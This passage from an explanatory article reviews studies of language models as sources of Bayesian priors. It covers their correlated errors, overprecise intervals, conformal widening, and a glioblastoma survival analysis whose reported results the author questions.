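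This repair suits prediction but not the web shop's search for a cause. If the software fitted each scenario's width to the data, every scenario would get its best possible score, and a badly wrong estimate would hurt its scenario's score much less than it should.

Averaging 20 answers was also no more accurate than using one, because the errors were nearly the same each time. Their correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and the two companies' models. An analyst who multiplied the priors as if they came from independent experts would get a much narrower prior in the same wrong place. Multiplying the priors from 20 of Gemini's answers for the diabetes data reduced the share of coefficients inside the 90 per cent ranges from 76 to 10 per cent.

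Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report how the outcome varies with a feature overall, instead of how it varies when the other features are held fixed. Houses with more bedrooms cost more, for example, but an extra bedroom may add little to the price if the floor area stays the same. A question about customers' average age doesn't have this ambiguity, so the error may not carry over to feature means.

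### Priors for a study of 28 patients

In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (November 2025), Evans, Felland and colleagues used priors from language models in an analysis of 28 adults with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Eight had received conventional radiotherapy and 20 had received fewer, larger doses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (the paper doesn't give the versions) each reviewed the literature and proposed a prior for the hazard ratio, where a value above 1 means a higher death rate with the larger doses. A radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible.

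Evans and colleagues report almost the same result with every prior and conclude that the choice hardly matters, which cannot be right if the analysis used the priors as stated. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior had a median of 2.76 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.99 to 10.4, so the estimate from the data is about 1.02 for the logarithm of the ratio, with a standard error of 0.60. Grok's prior had a location of 0.068 and a width of 0.093 on this scale, so it should have about 40 times the weight of the data. The last two columns show the results of combining each prior with the data using the formula for normal distributions.

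| Source of the prior | Prior median | Reported posterior median | Posterior median implied by the prior | Implied chance of a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 2.74 | 1.7 | 98% |
| Gemini | 1.10 | 2.68 | 1.2 | 84% |
| Grok | 1.07 | 2.71 | 1.1 | 84% |

The paper reports a chance of about 97.5 per cent for all three. Perhaps the software did not apply the informative priors. If applied correctly, two of them would have turned apparently convincing evidence against the larger doses into weak evidence of a small difference. The study therefore shows that chatbots can produce plausible priors within minutes, but it does not show that the conclusions stay the same whichever prior is used.

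Evans and colleagues propose that specialists check a model's prior instead of stating their own. Checking saves time, and people are often less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one. But a specialist who sees the model's number first may anchor on it. The oncologist also approved Grok's prior, which is so narrow that data from 28 patients could barely change it.

### Population averages, but no named event

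Two studies come closer to the marketing expert's task because they ask about averages and shares in a population. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, October 2025) asked models for priors on 178 statistics about health, jobs and company finance. Many were for subgroups, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes whose blood mercury lies in a given range. The characteristics were combined at random, so published sources were unlikely to contain the answers. The prompt told the models to express uncertainty about the population figure, "not the variation across individual observations".

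The tested models included GPT-4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B. Their priors were about as informative as five observations from the population. In the web shop, a prior as informative as five customers would have a width of about 2.2 years. Such priors can still be useful when the alternative is no prior. With five observations, the estimate using o4-mini's prior was better than the estimate using a nearly flat prior about 70 per cent of the time in all three subjects. Asking the models for quantiles instead of parameters made no important difference.

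Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in April 2026. Larger models were more accurate, but every model was severely overprecise, with 95 per cent intervals that contained the true value between 9 and 44 per cent of the time. By the same calculation as for people's ranges, even the intervals with the best rate needed to be 3.4 times as wide, a larger correction than people needed on other questions. More reasoning time widened the intervals but did not consistently improve calibration.

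Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with *conformal prediction*. For questions with known answers, they divided each estimate's error by the width of its stated interval and took roughly the 95th percentile of these ratios, which was usually between 2 and 5. The new intervals extend that many of the original widths on each side of the estimate, so they are usually 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, not two to five times as the paper says. Coverage was then close to 95 per cent in most cases.

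Neither study asked for a feature's standard deviation. Hobor and colleagues came closest by asking, for example, what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness, which depends partly on the spread. The models' answers to these personality questions beat a fixed guess of 50 per cent in 89 per cent of cases, but that guess is easy to beat when few people are extreme.

No published test seems to cover a language model's estimates of a feature's mean or spread under a named event. In the nearest work, models forecast a series with the help of a text about coming conditions, much as KURIT's maker revised its sales forecast. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) studies forecasts made from past values and a written description. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (October 2026), a benchmark, derives its descriptions from what later happened, so the model receives correct information about the future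 that the marketing expert has to predict. Both also concern forecasts of a series' next values. Like an estimate of the next customer's age, such forecasts would reveal little about the prior width.

### When a model could stand in for the expert

A language model costs little, produces a prior in minutes and is available when a company has no expert. An analyst can store the prompt and the output so that others can check them, although the same prompt may produce a different distribution next time. The evidence supports cautiously using the location of a model's prior when data are scarce, but gives much less support for using its width. These results come from the versions tested, and newer models may do better.

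A model is less likely to have memorized the test data for a future campaign than for a famous dataset, because nobody has published the campaign's results. The lack of local knowledge is a greater concern. A model's training data may cover the appeal of student discounts to young people, but not this shop's current customers, the wording of its advertisements or the size of the budget. Someone at the shop would have to supply these facts, and that person might give a better estimate than the model.

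Web search isn't a dependable substitute. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, it raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140 per cent and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77 per cent. GPT-5.2's error fell, but this could have been chance.

The shop could test a model on its own past campaigns, if the model had not seen the results, and use the errors to correct the widths. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, but their formula needs 19 for a 95 per cent interval, and few shops have run that many comparable campaigns. With 15 answers, the formula requires the sixteenth-smallest error, which does not exist.
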